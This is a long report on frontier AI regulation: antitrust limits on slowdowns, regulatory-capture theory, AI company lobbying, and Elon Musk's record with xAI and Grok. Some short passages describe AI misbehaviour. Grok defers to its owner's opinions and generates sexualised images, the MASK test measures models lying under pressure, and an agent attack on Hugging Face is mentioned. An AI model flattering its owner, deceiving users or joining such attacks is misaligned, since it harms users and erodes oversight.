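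A company can lawfully adopt a limit by itself if it has not agreed with competitors to do so, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as this kind of limit. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law, because the courts protect petitions to the government even when competitors make them together. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a plan, but customers and state governments could still sue. Only Congress can firmly protect companies from these suits, so Amodei's second step needs the government even if every company is willing.

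A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would halt construction of new AI data centres until federal safeguards were in place. A building site is much easier to inspect than a training run, and fewer new data centres would mean a smaller compute overhang. But companies could still train models in their existing data centres, benefit from better algorithms, and build abroad. The bill would also delay data centres meant only for serving customers, which most people worried about superintelligence are not trying to stop.

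Congress has not passed Sanders's bill or any of Amodei's principles. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and their leaders want to act. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

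In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

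A court order is the only measure in the table that could stop unwilling companies without new legislation, but an attempt to get one would be unlikely to succeed. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm they fear has not happened. Even if they won, the judge would have to decide which models counted as too advanced, who would inspect the companies and when the halt should end. The treaty drafters have spent years on those questions, and a San Francisco judge's ruling would not bind a laboratory in Beijing.

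## Whether calls for regulation serve the caller's business

Two of the main proposals for slowing AI, Anthropic's waiting period and OpenAI's perplexity limits, come from companies that would have to obey them. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know little about it turn to those companies for advice.

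A company could profit from warning about AI in several ways, and each should leave different evidence.

| How a warning could pay | Who would gain | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing rivals | A company that needs time to catch up, or a leader that wants to stay ahead | It supports a pause on terms that suit its place in the race, and loses interest when its place changes |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large companies | They ask for licences and expensive tests for everyone, and oppose exemptions for small firms |
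| Advertising the product's power | Companies seeking customers or investors | Warnings cluster around launches and share sales, and ask for nothing that would cost the company much |
| Heading off strict rules | Every company that a strict law would cover | Companies praise regulation in general but lobby against particular bills, or offer voluntary standards instead |

A company's lobbying is a useful test of why it calls for regulation. It would be expected to lobby for tougher laws if it wants costly rules to keep start-ups out, and for weaker ones if it is trying to prevent strict rules.

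### Stigler, rivals' costs and bootleggers

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can forbid people to compete, which no company can do by itself, and Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would use the government to keep newcomers out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

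Rules that look like safety measures can also protect an industry from competition. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound cargo limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds, even though the number of stations a truck serves doesn't affect how much it damages the road.

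Stigler also compared truck weight limits across American states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where trucks were less of a threat to the railways, and where the roads were better. Officials who only wanted to protect the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so his data don't rule out a public-interest motive. Fifty years later, an assessment in ProMarket listed his claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" as the first of the article's weaknesses.

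George Stigler also found that politics often favours small firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 per cent.

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more, because the rivals then have to raise their prices or leave the market. Suppose every AI developer must spend $10 million a year on audits. A company with annual sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue, and a company with sales of $20 million would spend half.

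*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two cases from the economist Sam Peltzman. The tests that American regulators require are far easier for established drug companies to afford than for small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. Peltzman argues that a rule may do good on balance and still reduce competition.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how regulation can serve both moral and business interests. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also made money for the bootleggers.

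Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in an essay the firm published in June 2023. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, his Baptists spread a moral panic about AI and his bootleggers exploit it. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. He writes that Congress passed Dodd-Frank partly to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and that those banks are now much larger.

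Andreessen also writes that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants for spreading AI panic is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor in AI companies who argues against rules for them is probably one too. But Andreessen accepts that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. In Yandle's story, likewise, the bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether Sunday drinking did any harm.

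### Critics who want opposite things

Two prominent AI researchers accused the companies of fearmongering just before the Bletchley summit. One of them, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on 29 October 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He argued that if they succeeded, regulation would wipe out open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and leave a few companies in control of the technology. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said it was better to discuss the dangers early than just before they arrived. According to the article, Meta was itself one of the largest companies releasing open-source models.

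Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear that AI would cause human extinction (Business Insider, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears*, 2023). He was particularly worried that this fear would lead to licensing requirements for AI.

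Sacks has made this accusation for longer than most. On 14 October 2025, Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic had supported California's SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and argued that simple national standards could protect smaller firms, according to The Decoder.

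In August 2026 Sacks said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences, and would hold up new models in long queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. On 12 September, hours after Amodei called for a slower pace, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Sacks's post, which said that if they refused, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

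Five days later, Karpf (2026) attacked the same plan from the other side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei is sincerely worried, but thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by making rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf wants the government to write and enforce the rules, and says the Federal Trade Commission could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* also doubts that the industry can be left to police itself.

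Sacks and Karpf could both be right about the same rule. A standard that Anthropic already meets would cost it almost nothing, cost a start-up much more, and do little to make Anthropic safer. Karpf would respond by taking control of the rules away from the companies, while Sacks would mostly do without rules, which would also benefit any frontier company that wants to avoid inspection.

The accusers have their own interests. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a tactic in which an industry complains of regulatory capture to escape regulation. The tactic works best on people who already distrust big companies.

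### What the companies have lobbied for

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others. Most interviewees worked in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One said that companies were not trying to build regulatory moats, because their products were not yet commercially successful. Another thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested, much as Karpf does, that large companies might want the law to require what they already did, so that competitors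 would have to match it.

The interviewees most often described industry influence over which subjects politicians discuss, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. One example was the claim that regulation would make America lose an AI race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees still did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

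Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and Wei and colleagues found some of the participants through people they knew. The study also records opinions about companies' aims, which outsiders can only infer. One of its reasons for doubting the moat theory no longer holds, because Anthropic now has a business worth protecting. Its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

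Lobbying records give a clearer picture of how much companies lobby than of what they lobby for. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues collected. Senior European Commission members held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry.

Where the records show what companies lobbied for, it was mostly weaker rules. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) mentions a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the AI Act's high-risk category narrowly for general-purpose systems. OpenAI sent it in September 2022, eight months before Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies had also pressed for a broad open-source exemption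 from the act, and for higher compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two interviewees mentioned the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that would have limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. The next year Anthropic backed SB 53, a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure. OpenAI's conduct fits the theory that companies want to prevent strict rules. Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify, because it accepted rules that bound it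 but preferred lighter ones.

Stuart Russell, who had advised on the 2023 pause letter, also thinks that industry influence has produced too little regulation. He said governments had been "lulled into inactivity" by decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation (Fortune, 2023). In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that this argument was very common. They defined 27 patterns of corporate influence and counted 249 cases in 100 articles published around the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most frequent were portraying regulation as excessive or outdated and getting around existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

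This count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it can't show what the laws would have looked like without the lobbying, but it agrees with the interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also agrees, although it opposes a central AI regulator and might be expected to stress the danger of regulatory moats. It concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such moats in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

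Companies might also capture a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not a means of capture. However, they studied only public comments, and much lobbying happens in private meetings.

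### What they asked for in 2026

By July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the three plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block the release of a model, similar to the US aviation regulator. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, beginning with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

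The theory that AI companies call for regulation to head off strict rules fits Hassabis's plan better than Amodei's, since the agency in Amodei's plan could block releases, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated approval process. Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to find it much harder.

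The September calls for a slower pace came when politicians were under pressure to act, with midterm elections 51 days away. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Sanders wanted. The timing fits this explanation, although the July attack on Hugging Face had also given the companies a new reason to worry.

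### Slowing rivals and selling the product

The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have suited companies that trailed OpenAI. A few signatories, including Musk, were running or starting such companies, but most of the others were not building competing models.

In 2026 suspicion shifted to the leading companies. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that the frontier companies could use a slowdown to keep their lead, Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. Whether a slowdown does this depends on its design. A waiting period delays all companies by about the same time, so the leader stays in front. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up.

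Anthropic, which Karpf describes as winning the race, proposed the wait. OpenAI, which he says Anthropic was beating, proposed the ceiling. Each company favours the rule that suits its position, which fits the accusation of self-interest. This is only suggestive, because both also gave technical reasons that other people can check. Meta is a counterexample. It was not among the four leading laboratories that backed a slower pace, so it had more to gain than they did from a pause at the frontier, yet Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated pause.

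According to the advertising theory, warnings that AI could kill everyone help sell it by implying that it is capable enough for business tasks such as accounting. The timing again gives this theory some support. Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, Olson reported that Anthropic was about to file for a share sale in which it hoped to raise $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation.

Investors, however, did not treat the warnings as good news, and markets around the world dipped on the Monday after the essay. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded, so the dip is not evidence of what investors thought of those two companies. Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other reasons for waiting, but a company using fear to sell shares would be more likely to go ahead. An advertiser would also have little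 reason to ask, as Amodei did, for an agency that could keep his product off the market.

### People with nothing to sell

Scott Alexander, who in 2015 criticised OpenAI's plan to publish its work, rejects all these theories. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 per cent or higher.

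Some people gave up money to voice their concerns. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

Andreessen would reply that safety researchers live on grants that depend on alarm. This may be true of some, but it doesn't explain well why others left much better-paid work. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Industry money also reaches universities, but a company has no obvious reason to pay academics to call its products dangerous unless one already accepts the theory that fear is good for business.

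Alexander's other main argument is that Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI years before he co-founded Anthropic. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a recorded debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

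This is strong evidence that Anthropic's business did not create Amodei's fears. It is much weaker evidence that the business did not shape the policies he supports, because a sincere person can come to prefer whichever rule suits his company. The investor Gavin Baker, a critic of Anthropic, took roughly this view in a post quoted by Olson, saying that Amodei was surely sincere but that the September proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

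### Whether thresholds protect small firms

In August 2026, Amodei answered the charge of raising rivals' costs. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. For example, SB 53's strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under an audit rule with that threshold, a company with sales of $20 million would not have to pay for a $10 million audit.

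Thresholds therefore address most of Sacks's complaint about start-ups, but they are a weaker answer to LeCun and Ng, who were defending open models. A small business may depend on another developer's large open model. If new duties lead that developer to stop releasing its models, the business loses its supplier even though the business itself is exempt. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Olson notes that an attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on them. American companies that use these models to save money, or to avoid depending on the frontier companies, would then have fewer alternatives to Anthropic and OpenAI.

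### When the motive matters

Amodei's motives don't make the arguments for regulating or slowing AI any stronger or weaker. Anyone can read SB 53, check the calculations in a model of the AI race, or examine the case for a waiting period, just as a homeowner can check for a leak when the roofer who reports it wants the work.

Musk's business interests matter when people have to take his word for something, such as what an unreleased model did in a test or how soon a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. A warning is weaker evidence of danger if the speaker would probably have given it anyway. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer would warn you 90 per cent of the time if it were, but also 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings are good for business. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise your estimate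 only to 27 per cent. It should raise your estimate to 53 per cent if it came from an independent examiner who was just as likely to warn you of a real danger but gave a false warning only 20 per cent of the time.

The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies when a company says its model is safe. The company has an even more obvious motive to say that than to warn of danger, so its assurances deserve at least as much suspicion as its warnings.

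Sacks's dare was sensible in one respect, since a company's statements are more credible when it gives something up to back them. OpenAI's training pause in August and Anthropic's later delay to its next model partly met the dare. But a refusal would not have proved what Sacks said it would, because in a trust dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still decline to go first.

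An independent outside examiner would reduce the need to trust anybody's motives. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei suggested it as an embedded evaluator, but according to Olson it has financial and personal ties to Anthropic that sceptics consider disqualifying. Safety organisations often employ former staff of the frontier companies and accept free use of those companies' models. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts until the company collapsed in 2001. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the AI company staff beside them to end up applying for jobs at those companies. Some people with connections in Washington have told Axios that they may start evaluation firms. Those firms would face the same problem unless somebody other than the AI companies paid them.

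## Musk's own conduct as a test

Musk has had his own AI company since 2023, so readers can compare what he asked of the industry with what he has done himself. The company, which makes the chatbot Grok, was named xAI until July 2026, then SpaceXAI, and was called SpaceXSI by late November.

### The pause letter and a new company

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter, which he signed as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. In April, Business Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train AI models. He also told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a rival to OpenAI's models.

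Musk did not break the letter's terms, which asked only for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. xAI's first model, released that November, scored closer to GPT-3.5 on the company's own tests. But this also means that the pause would not have restricted him, and it would have held OpenAI in place while he hired staff and installed chips. He had reason to sign whether he was worried about AI or wanted time to catch up, so his signature is poor evidence of his motive.

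When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could. He did not think a pause was realistic, so xAI would try to build superintelligence well. Altman had reasoned in much the same way when he proposed OpenAI in 2015.

Musk's plan for building AI well was to make it "maximally curious". He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep humanity around because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak safeguard because an AI could find people interesting and still confine them, as biologists do with mice. Developers also have no reliable way to give a model a motive they choose.

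### A bill he supported and laws he fought

On 26 August 2024 Musk posted that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, though he described the decision as a "tough call". The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would almost certainly have applied to xAI, which was about to switch on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee. At $2 an hour for each chip, the cost of a training run using the whole cluster would have passed the bill's $100 million threshold in three weeks.

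This is the best evidence that Musk still wanted regulation once he had something to lose, because the bill would have bound his own company as well as OpenAI. The evidence is not conclusive, since OpenAI had come out against the bill the week before, and Musk, who had just sued OpenAI again, may have been glad to take the other side.

His later record is more mixed. Musk was one of Trump's closest advisers in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting large training runs. Musk does not appear to have objected to the revocation, though the order came closer than anything else in American law to giving the government the insight into AI that he had been requesting since 2017.

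In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Neither law is about catastrophic risk, and xAI did not sue over SB 53, the California law that is. A person could fight both laws and still sincerely want a regulator for superintelligence. But the California suit is harder to reconcile with what Musk said at Bletchley, where he called "simply having insight" very powerful, because AB 2013 only requires developers to disclose information.

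The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, and it called other parts of the act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, while Meta signed none. xAI avoided the commitments in the other two chapters but accepted the one that covers the dangers Musk talks about.

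### Safety plans and their deadlines

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI (2025) met the deadline with a draft dated 10 February. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover anything the company was then building or selling. xAI promised an updated version within three months.

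The update came on 20 August, more than three months late. In the meantime, xAI had released Grok 4, its most capable model, without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Researchers at two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish the results until August.

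xAI's August framework covered malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, it relied on a test called MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and said that xAI had not replied to the criticism. The objection is sound, because a model could answer honestly in a short conversation and still join an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The limit would also be lax even for a test of honesty.

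xAI dated the next version 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, and stated in it that the document complies with that law. A further revision, dated 30 June (xAI, 2026), uses terms from the safety chapter of the European code. In it, xAI sorts risky behaviour into three kinds: how easily people can abuse a model, harmful tendencies such as deceiving the user, and abilities such as hacking that have both good and bad uses. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of such models that August.

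xAI therefore missed the deadline it had set for itself but was on time when a law set the date. That is only a few documents from one company, and a framework shows what a developer says it will do, not what it does. Still, the pattern supports what Musk told the governors in 2017, that companies under competitive pressure need a regulator.

### Grok's failures

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, and promised to publish those instructions and monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed a faulty update, which it said had been live for 16 hours.

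Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to Nolan, the company said the model had no opinion of its own and was trying "to align itself with the company". The company changed the model's instructions and published the new ones.

The worst episode came at the start of 2026. Hajdari (2026), in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*, reports that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as imagery of minors. Regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Its automatic reply to reporters' requests for comment was "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors.

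None of these failures threatened humanity's survival, but each was easy to foresee or to find by testing, and xAI mostly repaired the damage after the public noticed it. Musk had said that this cycle of harm followed by correction would be too slow for AI.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of academics and governance experts grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025 xAI came fourth of eight, with a D, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Fortune (2025) reported. By July 2026 it had fallen to seventh of nine, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and had a failing grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives these marks:

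| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | D+ | F |

The panel bases its grades partly on what companies publish, so a secretive company can score worse than it deserves. The F for existential safety does little to distinguish xAI, because six of the nine companies got one and none did better than a D+. The F for current harms distinguishes it more, since only Mistral also got one. The institute has no obvious grudge against Musk, who gave it $10 million and sat on its advisory board.

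Zuckerberg has mocked predictions of doom since 2017 and in 2026 opposed a coordinated slowdown, yet Meta scored higher than Musk's company in every area except existential safety, where both failed.

### A rival becomes a customer

Musk built computing power faster than almost anyone. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) notes that his company xAI put up its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in under four months. xAI installed dozens of natural gas turbines to power the site. Civil rights groups protested that the turbines worsened air pollution in a mostly Black neighbourhood, according to The Standard.

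Musk soon had more chips than Grok could use, as it needed only 11 per cent of Colossus's capacity, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026). In May 2026 SpaceX leased the whole site to Anthropic. The deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI kept a second supercomputer, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

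Only months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and said that it hated Western civilisation. Now he said that nobody he had met there had "set off my evil detector". Advisor Perspectives points out that he changed his mind just as Anthropic became a potential customer.

Musk also claimed a "right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Hajdari notes that the press release didn't mention this condition, that nobody has confirmed whether the contract includes it, and that Musk set no threshold for harm. Musk's earlier proposals for a regulator didn't set one either. If the clause exists, it makes Musk a private regulator of a competitor that rents compute from him.

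### Changing positions in 2026

Musk next proposed that AI companies review one another. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) describes an interview recorded on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Musk wanted the leading companies to discuss safety every few weeks and give each other a week or two with new models before release. The government would act only if a company failed to deal with a known problem. He thought officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge what was fit for release.

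Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults in a model, but they also have reasons to exaggerate the faults, copy the model, or go easy on a company that will soon review theirs. A company that is behind would learn the most from an early look. Musk once told Rogan that he preferred a government agency because firms capture industry bodies more easily, and he does not seem to have explained why he stopped worrying about this. His company had also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, where six other companies share information about threats, though not unreleased models. His plan would also have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack, as would any check made only at release.

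In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding software. Peers had suggested in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI* that Musk wanted Cursor mainly because xAI could not catch up in coding. According to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, Musk told Cursor's staff that his AI unit had fallen behind and that he was not used to losing. He also said that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else.

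Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who builds something that nobody can control. It might matter because developers could shape an AI system's values while they still can, and they might choose different values. But that would be an argument for Musk only if his company were better than others at giving a model good values, and Grok's record suggests the opposite.

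On 1 September Musk told a meeting of G20 ministers that new things "must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", and he criticised the European Union for slowing technology down, according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). In *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야*, a Korean report of the same session, 정 (2026) summarises his view as permitting new technology in principle and regulating it when problems arise.

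In 2017 Musk told the governors that AI was the rare case where this approach would fail. He could still believe that, since the session covered emerging technologies in general and he had told Sunak that most software needs no oversight. But much of his talk was about AI. He forecast a shortage of at least 15 gigawatts of power for AI chips in 2027 and advised countries to build power stations and offer the electricity to AI companies. Neither report mentions an exception for the most dangerous systems.

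Eleven days later, Musk posted "Dario is right". Berkowitz writes that this shocked people who follow AI, because Musk had "pointedly" kept out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. For example, he had not signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. He did not say in the post which of Amodei's proposals he accepted. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company and rules that would bind the companies before anything went wrong, which is nearly the opposite of what Musk had told the G20.

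Self-interest does not clearly explain the post. Slower frontier AI development would have given SpaceXAI time to catch up, but it could also have reduced demand for the chips Musk was renting to Anthropic. Outside evaluators would probably have embarrassed his company more than they would Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, the post committed him to nothing and may have pleased an important customer.

Musk signed the White House accord on 29 September. Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that Trump stressed that the industry would police itself. Self-policing is closer to Musk's July proposal than to Amodei's plan.

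### Whether SpaceXAI slowed down

There is no public sign that SpaceXAI slowed down for safety. In June, Musk announced plans to release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

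Less than two weeks after agreeing with Amodei, Musk predicted that his company would match Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 within two to three months. He thought it could take the lead in about six months if it kept accelerating, according to IT之家's *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI 约 6 个月后就能领跑* (2026). Amodei's plan would allow a developer that is behind to catch up, which can be done without pushing the frontier forward, but taking the lead would push it forward. Musk did not mention any limit on how fast he would try to do that.

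SpaceXAI did cut back in other ways. In September it ended an AI tutoring programme and disbanded the team behind Grok's image tools, and it moved staff from other work to Grok's main functions. Kitson links these cuts to profitability. Musk had been pressing his engineers to think about revenue per chip rather than benchmark scores. IT之家, citing The New York Times, reports that in August he briefly renamed an internal chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete".

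Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing power, due in December 2026. That is nearly as much as the $3.2 billion in total revenue that SpaceX's stock market filing had shown for xAI and the social network X combined. SpaceX also planned to spend $74 billion on new data centres in Texas and Arizona. The leases may slow Musk's own models, because Grok cannot use the chips he rents out. But they give more computing power to a company with better models, which speeds up the frontier development that he agreed should slow down.

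### Three readings of the record

Musk's earliest warnings fit the view that he is sincere but fatalistic, because he gave them before he had helped found any AI laboratory. He also kept asking for regulation between leaving OpenAI's board in 2018 and founding xAI in 2023, when he had no frontier laboratory to protect. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at roughly 10 or 20 per cent. At the launch of Grok 4 he said he expected AI to be good for people, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

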